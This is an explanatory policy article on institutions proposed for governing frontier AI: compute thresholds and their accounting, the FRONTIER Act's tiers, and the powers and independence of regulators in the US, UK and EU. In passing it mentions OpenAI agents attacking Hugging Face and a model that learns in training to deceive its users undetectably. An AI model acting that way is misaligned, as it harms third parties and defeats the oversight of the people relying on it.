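# Institutions proposed for governing advanced AI: regulators, compute tracking, certification and provenance systems

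## The list of institutions and the problems they are meant to solve

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A few companies, called frontier developers, train them. Since 2023, researchers, executives and lawmakers have proposed much the same institutions for governing these models: a public regulator for AI, some way of tracking the specialised chips that AI runs on, outside auditors who examine and certify models, and technical marks that show where a piece of content or a copy of a model came from. Some of these now exist in law in Europe and a few American states, while others exist only in bills.

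An early and widely read version of the list appears in *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. The institute published it on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading lab announced such a pause. The letter eventually received 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

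The list, near the end, sets out the minimum that developers and policymakers should build in the meantime: regulators dedicated to AI; tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power; provenance and watermarking to distinguish real content from synthetic and trace leaked models; auditing and certification; liability for harm; public funding for safety research; and institutions to cope with the economic and political disruption that AI will bring.

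Three weeks after the letter, the Future of Life Institute published a fourteen-page policy paper with much stronger proposals, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023). The letter had called for computing power to be tracked. *Policymaking in the Pause* proposed that governments make access to large amounts of compute (the computing power used to train or run a model, and the chips that supply it) conditional on a completed risk assessment. Firmware on the chips would alert regulators to unauthorised large training runs, and sellers of chips and cloud computing would carry out know-your-customer checks to establish who the buyer is.

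Proposals for auditing became stricter in the same way. An auditor accredited by an official body would have to certify a high-risk system before anyone deployed it. To be certified, the developer would have to show that it had reduced the system's risks and disclose any that remained. The institute contrasted this with the voluntary American framework of the time, which let a company "accept" the risks it created for everybody else.

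The paper also sensibly split the watermarking item in two, since a hidden signal in a photograph and a hidden signal in a model solve different problems. Its example for the second was LLaMA, a Meta model that someone leaked in March 2023. A month later, Meta still did not know who had leaked it. The institute also proposed strict liability for developers of general-purpose systems, meaning they would pay for the harm those systems cause even if no one had been careless. It compared an estimate of about 100 full-time safety researchers worldwide, which it acknowledged in a footnote was probably too low, with nearly $100 billion of private AI investment in 2022, and asked for a quarter of the resources of any new national AI lab to go to safety research. The paper dropped the item about economic and political disruption.

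### How a frontier model is made and released

To make a frontier model, a developer first buys or rents tens of thousands of specialised chips, wired together in data centres, and runs training on them for weeks or months. The software gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. Later rounds reward good answers and completed tasks instead.

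Engineers measure the computation used in training in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A chip that can perform 10^15 of them a second, and does useful work 40% of the time, performs about 3.5 × 10^19 in a day. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy 30,000 such chips for a little over three months. Many proposals start with the chips because using so many for so long is hard to do by accident and fairly hard to hide.

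The adjusted numbers are the model's weights. They are what the money paid for, and they fit in a set of files. Anyone with a copy of the files, including a thief, can run the model. Running a finished model to get answers or actions from it is called inference. The developer usually tests the model, and often uses it inside the company, before releasing it. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies after that.

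| Stage | What happens | Who or what would act there |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | The developer assembles its compute | Chip tracking; know-your-customer checks by sellers and cloud companies |
| Training | Months of computation produce the weights | Reports of large runs to a regulator; risk assessment as a condition of access to compute |
| Finished weights | The developer tests the model and uses it internally | Auditors, certifiers and government testers; marks in the model that help to trace a leak |
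| Release | The developer sells access or publishes the weights | A licensing authority, or a regulator with power to block or delay |
| Use | People and software run the model, and its output spreads | Watermarks and other provenance marks on content; incident reports; courts, through liability |

A dedicated regulator would have work to do at every stage. Research funding pays for better methods of testing and control, which auditors and developers then use, so it falls outside the stages.

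The usefulness of a check depends on where it falls in the chain from chips to released models. A certificate required only at release comes late if the developer has already been using the model internally for months. An order to withdraw a model does not affect weights that others have already downloaded. Chip tracking comes early enough, but there is no model to examine at that stage.

### Seeing, judging and acting

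The proposed institutions are meant to monitor what developers are building, judge whether it is safe enough, and act on that judgment. Chip tracking, incident reports and provenance marks help with monitoring. Auditors and certifiers judge safety, and regulators, licensing authorities and courts act on the findings. The blueprint for a national AI agency in *Policymaking in the Pause*, which the Future of Life Institute took from the economist Anton Korinek, combines nearly the same three tasks. The agency would monitor progress in AI, decide which systems it oversees, order impact assessments and audit companies, and it would have enforcement powers to address the risks it found.

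With a perfect register of chips, officials would know that a company had run 30,000 of them for three months, but not whether the resulting model could help someone design a pathogen. Compute correlates with capability, as the institute argued, so it can indicate which models to examine, but it can't replace the examination. Disclosure laws have a similar gap. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that California's S.B. 53 has developers publish their safety frameworks and state whether they used an outside evaluator. The developer still decides whether to use one. Defenders of such laws reply, reasonably, that publication lets researchers, journalists and customers do the judging. That works to the extent that outsiders can check what a company publishes, and companies have good reasons to publish little about the more dangerous capabilities.

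Auditors who cannot see who is training models have the opposite problem, because they can examine only the models that developers bring them. The policy paper gives an example from the chip trade. In 2022 the United States began to require licences for exporting advanced chips, but only to certain destinations. Nobody had to report a large stock of chips building up inside the country, and companies in the restricted destinations avoided the rule by renting compute from cloud providers. An auditor would not know about a model trained this way unless its developer disclosed it.

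A government may also be able to see and judge the risks but have no suitable power to act. The United States was close to this position in mid-2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, had voluntary agreements with five leading companies to evaluate models before release. CSIS reports that on 12 June the federal government used an export control directive to cut off access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, for people who were not US citizens. Because such a measure sorts users by citizenship, it shuts out a harmless Canadian researcher and does nothing about an American with bad intentions.

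The open letter's main demand would have meant acting without a way to track training runs or judge whether systems were safe. The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", with a government moratorium if the labs refused. But in March 2023 no government kept a register of large training runs, so officials could not have told a lab that had paused from one that had only stopped announcing its work. Nor had anyone worked out which tests would end the pause; the letter required that systems be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", a standard from criminal trials. The signatories seem to have understood the difficulty, since their list of institutions reads like a list of what a pause would need to work. Opponents of regulation also have a fair point that a regulator with strong powers and weak evidence will block harmless models as well as dangerous ones, which hurts everyone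 who would have used them.

### From licences to disclosure and back

In 2023 OpenAI publicly supported licensing, the strongest of these ideas, under which the developer of a powerful model would need an authority's permission to proceed. In October of that year President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report very large training runs, and the results of their safety tests, to the federal government. The order was mostly a way to keep the government informed. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

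The European Union enacted its AI Act in June 2024. According to a comparison by CSIS, the European rules cover more models and a wider set of harms than any American state law.

California's legislature passed a stronger bill that same summer. S.B. 1047 put duties on developers, companies that supply compute and even auditors, and it provided for shutting models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The laws that followed were weaker. Newsom signed S.B. 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. A version of each had required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement before signature, though Illinois kept it in its S.B. 315. The shutdown provision did not return in any of these bills. The states therefore required disclosure, wavered over outside evaluation and mostly did not provide for intervention. CSIS treats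 this as an emerging consensus, and it may be one, but CSIS also observes that the bills that passed mirror what the industry already does. Such duties require little change from the companies, so agreement on them is little evidence that they are sufficient.

In 2025, the federal government tried to stop states from regulating AI. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it, and in December a presidential order set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The federal attitude changed in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House briefly explored a government review of the most capable systems before their release, but the resulting order, issued in June, made the review voluntary.

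Days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The provision that drew the most attention would have preempted, or overridden, state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes this provision and reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. After seven weeks of feedback, the sponsors narrowed the preemption and moved the part on the Commerce Department into a separate bill.

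Obernolte and Trahan introduced that bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. The bill aims to create a national system in which frontier developers disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents, outsiders check the largest developers, and the Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The House referred it to two committees the same day it was introduced, which is the last action on record in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service.

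The bill covers all three tasks, which helps explain its reception. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he said it still had flaws he wanted fixed, in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. Congress still moved slowly. In September, ten House members, including Obernolte and Trahan, pressed House leaders to act after OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

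*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three competing frontier AI bills as of early December: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act; the SAFE AI Act, a draft from House members Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy; and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would displace stronger state laws, which had been the selling point of the June draft. Schiff's bill goes furthest by requiring developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model, much as OpenAI suggested in 2023.

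## Who is covered: thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending

A law on frontier models needs a definition that companies can apply to themselves, preferably before they build a model it covers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a separate legal category for the most advanced systems as one of the few ideas on which industry and government mostly agree. They agree much less on where to set the threshold for that category.

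Most laws and bills start from training compute, which a developer can roughly estimate before there is a model to test, because it has to book the chips in advance. Caputo (2025) adds that officials can track the resources involved and use the "scaling laws" of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, to estimate roughly how capable the model will be. The burden also falls on companies that can afford it, since a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million in chip time alone, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip.

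### Estimating the compute of a model

Engineers estimate training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the token passes through the model, and working out how to adjust it afterwards takes about four more operations. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and for these models N is the number of parameters used for each token.

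Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, lists the same figure.

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) FLOP, or 9 × 10^25. That is nine times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and 10% below the 10^26 threshold in the main American bills.

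Suppose the developer then uses another 2 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards good results. The total rises to 1.1 × 10^26. The FRONTIER Act counts later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial changes together with the original run, so the developer now has a frontier model. The second stage accounts for 18% of the total, which is no longer unusual. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that developers once used about 1% of training compute after pretraining, and that by mid-2025 industry observers put the share at 10 to 20%.

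The bill's wording may cover more companies than its drafters intended. If a small company downloads an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and trains it further with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, one reading of the definition would count all 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP as the company's own, even though someone else paid for most of it.

A regulator with the developer's records can easily do this calculation. Outsiders often can't, because many leading developers publish neither number. In those cases, Epoch AI infers compute from a model's test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, the example's true compute could be from 4 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which could be above or below the American threshold. Enforcement therefore depends on developers keeping honest records, or on inspectors who can see them.

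### The European and American lines

The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP goes back to President Biden's 2023 executive order. No model on the market had reached it at the time, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), which finds no strong technical basis for the number. Supporters of S.B. 1047, the vetoed California bill, mostly defended it as a rough proxy for the generation of models after GPT-4.

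California's S.B. 53 kept the computing-power threshold and reserved its strictest rules for developers with at least $500 million in revenue. New York's RAISE Act at first also covered distilled models, which are trained on a stronger model's outputs, and set a minimum of $100 million in compute costs. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language. Illinois also uses California's definition.

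The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", but the developer can rebut this by demonstrating that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommended a similar approach in 2024, with compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny.

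*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on earlier work to compare possible levels for a compute threshold. A threshold below the frontier burdens developers of harmless models, one at the frontier may take effect after some dangerous capabilities have appeared, and one above it covers only future models whose capabilities nobody can predict well. The paper placed 10^26 floating-point operations above the frontier in early 2025, but Epoch estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 to train Grok 3, released that February.

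Drafts of international agreements show that the choice of compute threshold rests little on measurement. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares four drafts that specify compute limits. One would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and require licensing or monitoring from 10^22, while two others would prohibit it only above 10^27, a threshold a thousand times higher.

### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

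The July 2026 text of the bill, as published on Trahan's House website, combines a compute line with tests of company size:

| Tier | Training compute of a model | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than 10^26 FLOP | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large frontier developer | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
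| Very large frontier developer | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A company enters the bottom tier when it starts training such a model. Each higher tier carries the duties of the tiers below it, and only the top tier has to retain a government-licensed assessor. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, explained the design by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", in a statement quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

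A company enters either of the upper tiers only if it and its affiliates together meet both the revenue and the spending figures. A laboratory that had raised $12 billion from investors and sold nothing would therefore stay in the bottom tier even after spending all of it. This spares start-ups some paperwork, but a lack of customers doesn't seem to make a company's model less dangerous. The June draft went further. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft counted a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million, so the same laboratory would have had no duties as a frontier developer.

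The spending test is harder to avoid through accounting choices because it covers money for development, training, modification, security and evaluation, whether the company books it as an expense or an investment. But a company that rents out data centres and also trains models in them would still have to decide how much of the cost belongs to training, and would have reason to choose a low figure.

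Counting spending on security and evaluation also means that a developer just under the $1 billion threshold moves closer to it by hiring more safety testers. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns against rules that discourage responsible precautions in this way. These sums are presumably small next to the cost of chips, but a rule could easily exclude them.

### What happens as training becomes cheaper

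Both thresholds cover more models every year. Epoch's published list ends in mid-2025, and the totals are higher now. It has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that Epoch thought were below that threshold but could not rule out. Among the models with a numerical estimate, only Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 exceeded 10^26 FLOP, and the figure for Claude is speculative.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP of training compute by the start of 2027, with 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. It projected more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that by the end of 2028, between 45 and 148 models would likely exceed 10^26 FLOP, with a median of 81. Its median estimate for models above 10^25 FLOP was 165. Epoch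 counts all variants of one training run as a single model, so a regulator that counted each release separately would find more.

To account for this growth, the FRONTIER Act would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending at least every two years. The bill would let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds by regulation, but not lower them.

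That restriction matters because training becomes cheaper for two reasons. When chips improve, the same money buys more FLOP, so more companies pass 10^26 and the law covers models that are ordinary by then. Raising the threshold fixes this. When algorithms improve, a given ability takes fewer FLOP. If the requirement halved every year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2029. A company could then build it with an eighth of the FLOP in the American threshold and have no duties under the bill, and only Congress could lower the threshold to cover that company.

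The bill's criteria fit awkwardly with the one-way power. The Under Secretary must choose the threshold that best captures developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and must take algorithmic efficiency into account. Applying those criteria could well lead to a lower threshold. By contrast, the Center for Data Innovation notes that the European Commission may amend its thresholds as algorithms and hardware improve. S.B. 53 requires only an annual reassessment.

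There is still a respectable case for barring officials from lowering the compute line. Companies below the line know that no official can bring them under the law by moving it, and the decision to widen the law stays with elected legislators. Many opponents of AI regulation fear that kind of widening. In October 2026 David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to a bill drafted by Anthropic that set a line at 10^25 FLOP. He wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A line at 10^25 with no other condition would reach many more companies over time. Revenue or spending tests address that worry more directly than a ban on lowering the compute line does.

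### Capability that training compute does not measure

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that the relation between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too fast for thresholds to work well. OpenAI's o1, released that September, is a good example. It reasons at length before answering. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, o1 clearly outperformed other frontier models in mathematics and coding, and it did better the more computation it used on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, could also outperform many frontier models in those subjects. Experts disagree about whether S.B. 1047 would have covered o1, but it almost certainly would not have covered o1-mini.

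*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes four techniques that raise capability while saving on training compute. A developer can use more compute when the model answers (inference), fine-tune a finished model heavily, expand a trained model into a larger one, or use a strong model to train a new one, as in distillation. The FRONTIER Act's definition covers heavy fine-tuning, and probably expansion, because it adds the compute used for later changes to that of the original run. It does not count inference, and it does not clearly count the compute behind a stronger model toward the total for a model distilled from it.

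Suppose a company spends 5 × 10^26 FLOP on a large model and then distils it into a small one using 10^25 FLOP. The large model makes the company a frontier developer. But the bill requires a published report before release only for frontier models, and the small model does not qualify as one. The company could therefore release it without a report, even if it kept most of the large model's dangerous abilities. A separate company that distilled the large model from outside might have no duties at all. New York's original text would have helped here, so its removal in March was a loss.

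Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a system in which dozens or hundreds of small models work in parallel. There is no good reason to assume that such a system is less dangerous than one large model just because each small model took less compute to train.

Developers and regulators can also disagree about how to count training compute. It is unclear whether the total should include compute used to generate training data with other models, or compute from runs that failed and restarted from a saved copy. A future model might keep learning while customers use it, so its training would never clearly end. States with identical thresholds could cover different models because their officials count differently, and a developer near a threshold will choose the method that keeps it below. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* proposes seven accounting principles to reduce this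 sort of gaming.

I would not conclude from all this that compute is useless, and neither would most critics.

Most of these examples involve a small model from a company that also has a large one, so a compute threshold still covers most of the right companies, even if it misses some of their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who oppose using compute as the main trigger, acknowledge that no one has found a technical property of models that is a better proxy.

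### Triggers based on uses, capabilities and companies

A legislature can regulate how people use AI models rather than the models themselves. Texas considered such a bill, H.B. 1709, until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and business users of AI that influenced decisions in areas such as employment, banking and health care. Ball and Ramakrishnan read its definition of a decision as so broad that an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

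Use-based rules suit harms that depend on the setting, such as discrimination in lending. They work badly for a model that learns during training to deceive people, because its users can't detect or fix the problem. They also miss a developer that uses a dangerous model only for its own research, unless the law lists that use. Users are best placed to evade such a rule, because they can describe a program's output as advice and have a manager approve it without reading it.

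Rules based on measured capabilities address the actual concern most directly. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes to cover models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, with tests of revenue and spending to pick out very large developers. In practice it also relies on numerical thresholds, which The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports as more than 10^25 FLOP, together with either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in spending on AI research and development. Because either sum is enough, the laboratory with $12 billion and no customers would be covered. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

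Under a capability threshold, someone must test a model to learn whether the law applies to it. If a bad result brings new duties, a developer has a reason to test lightly or not at all, and the public currently relies on developers for much of what it knows about these risks. Dangerous abilities may also appear partway through training, when they are hardest to measure. Capability tests therefore work better for deciding what a covered developer must do than for deciding who is covered. The European rebuttal avoids part of this problem because a developer above the threshold gains nothing by avoiding tests.

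Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies rather than individual models. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The threshold is about three times the annual spending rate in the FRONTIER Act's middle tier, and it has no revenue condition. They compare AI developers to banks, whose products change quickly and whose safety depends on how the whole firm behaves. A company-wide rule can cover risks that aren't properties of a model, such as a stolen algorithm or an employee who sabotages the security systems. It also removes the need to decide when an altered model becomes a new one.

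Ball has also drafted a statute whose threshold is an average of 25 million monthly users in the United States. The statute would cover products that many people depend on, but not a powerful model that its developer keeps in-house.

A company could try to escape a spending threshold by dividing its research among several firms. Banking and labour law already have tests for treating such firms as one, and the split would be easy to notice because there are so few companies at the frontier. But the definition of affiliates still needs careful drafting. The FRONTIER Act's July text defines them as entities linked by control "through an intermediary", whereas American securities rules cover both direct control and control through intermediaries. Read literally, the bill could leave out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. A court might well interpret the bill to include direct control,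 but a company with $10 billion at stake can afford to argue otherwise.

A spending threshold's more serious weakness is that it excludes small companies by design. If dangerous abilities become cheap, a firm that spends $50 million could build a model that helps people make biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and suggest separate rules if there are only a manageable number of such firms, or heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure if the abilities spread widely. They say they have no very good answer to the wider problem.

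## A dedicated AI regulator: where it sits, what it can demand and who works there

Once a law defines which developers it covers, an institution has to receive their filings, read them critically and pursue companies that file late or lie. This institution could be a testing centre that relies on companies' voluntary cooperation, an office inside a ministry, or a commission partly independent of the government of the day.

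### Testing centres

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department laboratory that develops measurement methods and guidance but does not regulate. Developers let CAISI test their models voluntarily. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. The centre has no founding statute, so a Commerce Secretary can replace its director or close it.

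On 25 June 2026, the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Obernolte that would write the centre into law and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A June text of H.R. 9363 from the House Science Committee (2026) would keep such a centre inside NIST, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and give the Secretary 60 days to set it up. Writing a centre into law makes it harder to abolish, but does not by itself oblige a developer to hand over a model.

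Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work with more money. The government founded it in November 2023 within its science and technology department. By 2025 the institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It had also tested unreleased models from several leading American companies, though it too has no legal right to demand a model.

Companies may well share more with testers who can't fine them, and engineers from AI labs may prefer testing models to doing paperwork. But the centre can't stop a developer from declining a test, limiting it or ignoring the result.

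### Offices inside a ministry

The June 2026 draft of Obernolte and Trahan's bill would have turned CAISI into a regulator. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the draft authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, plus fees from auditors and large developers. CAISI could also have paid technical experts above the ordinary federal pay scale, which stops a little under $200,000.

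The FRONTIER Act dropped these provisions. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, notes that the July text never mentions CAISI. The bill creates the post of Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in one line of its definitions, which says only that the Secretary of Commerce makes the appointment. It authorises no money or special hiring powers, and the only fee the office may charge developers is limited to the cost of registering them. Congress could still fund the office through its annual spending bills.

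The President appoints the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them, so senators can question them in public before they take office. The Secretary alone would appoint this one. In American law the power to appoint an officer normally includes the power to dismiss them, so the Secretary could also remove the Under Secretary at any time.

That makes the Secretary's views important. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, observes that the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. Bullock still thinks it is worth establishing a regulator in law, because a later Secretary, or Lutnick himself after a bad scare, would then have legal powers ready to use.

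Trahan's revision of 19 November provides for an Office of AI Security in the department, but the legal wording on funding, hiring and dismissal was still to come when she released the summary. The sponsors of the rival SAFE AI Act also released an outline that day rather than a bill. It proposes safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties under federal oversight, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

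Commerce is an odd place for a safety regulator, because its main job is to help American business. The Atomic Energy Commission similarly both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split it up, largely because critics thought it put promotion ahead of regulation. On the other hand, Commerce already has CAISI's testers and the officials who control chip exports, and a new department would start without either.

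The EU AI Office also sits inside a ministry, although its name suggests a more independent body. The European Commission set it up in 2024 within its digital directorate. The Commission funds the office from EU funds and can move its head, a Commission official, to another post. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them work on research funding and AI adoption instead of supervising models.

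The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers of any body described here. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and require a developer to reduce a risk. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Commissions after *Trump v. Slaughter*

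For most of the last century, Americans who wanted a regulator to be independent of the President would have proposed a commission. Commissioners served fixed terms, and the President could dismiss them only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court overruled that decision. The case arose from President Trump's 2025 dismissal of FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for a 6–3 majority that officials who wield the President's executive power must answer to him, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Supreme Court cements Trump’s power over agencies long considered independent*. The law firm DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal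 Reserve independence* (2026) concludes that a President can now remove the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will.

Congress can still create an AI commission with several members, a separate budget and its own staff, and require the members to deliberate together and explain their decisions. But it can't stop a President from dismissing members who disagree with him. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the FTC's only remaining commissioners are Republicans, because Trump fired the two Democrats.

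But in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court declined to let Trump remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor* (2026), this suggests that the central bank has a distinct constitutional status. An AI regulator would struggle to claim the same status because it would write rules and punish companies, much as the FTC does.

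The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* explains that the ruling concerns agencies that exercise executive power, so Congress might still be able to protect the members of a board that only tested models and published the results. But such a board would have to leave enforcement to officials whom the President can dismiss, and nobody knows yet which boards the courts will let Congress protect. A July 2026 bill from the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, and any such board with power over companies would face the same constitutional problem.

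| Body | Powers over developers | Money | Staff | Who can dismiss the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | None; companies volunteer models | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | Small team within NIST | Commerce Secretary |
| UK AI Security Institute | None; companies volunteer models | About £66 million a year (2025) | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | The department, under civil service rules |
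| Under Secretary in the July FRONTIER Act | Rules, registration and reports; others sue for fines | No sum authorised; fees for registration only | None specified | Commerce Secretary |
| US independent commission | Whatever Congress grants | Whatever Congress grants | Its own | President, at will |
| EU AI Office | Documents, evaluations, corrective measures and fines, some through the Commission | Part of the Commission's budget | More than 125 (2025) | European Commission |

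The democratic argument for political control is that if an official can hold back a product that hundreds of millions of people use, voters should be able to remove whoever is responsible. But a President could also use the regulator to favour one company or punish another. Bullock points out that the June order cutting off Anthropic's Fable model gave the company no due process, and that some online commentary was about the administration's motives. Published criteria and a right to go to court would help guard against such abuse, whoever can fire the regulator.

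### Registration, frameworks and reports

The July text of the FRONTIER Act on Trahan's House website requires a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model. The statement gives the company's names, offices, contacts and owners. The Under Secretary cannot refuse a complete statement, so this is registration rather than a licence.

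A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, while a publicly traded company must list only those who own at least half. Most publicly traded companies would have no one to list. The public loses little information as a result, because securities law already makes large shareholders of these companies identify themselves.

The fine for operating unregistered is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. The smallest company in this tier spends an average of $333 million a year on AI, so a year's fine is about 1% of its AI budget. Most companies would register anyway, since the form is short and the Under Secretary publishes a list of registered companies.

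A large developer must also publish a safety framework explaining how it will identify and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework must cover, among other things, which test results would cause concern, how the developer decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and how it protects the model's weights. The developer must follow the framework and publish a justification within 30 days of making any significant change to it.

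A law that requires companies to keep their promises gives them a reason to promise little. Bullock gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complies with California's law by publishing a minimal framework in general terms. California has no realistic way to make xAI provide as much detail as its competitors do. The FRONTIER Act has the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year.

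Every frontier developer must also publish a report when it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from the published version, but the Under Secretary receives the full report. Large developers also submit a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This matters because the world's most capable model may not have been released to customers.

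### Rules and fines

Written rules specify what a company must do to comply with a phrase such as "risk thresholds". An American agency normally publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, considers them and then issues a final version. Opponents can challenge that version in court. Bullock regards this rulemaking power as the main advantage of a federal law over state laws, because federal departments have decades of practice and no state agency can match them.

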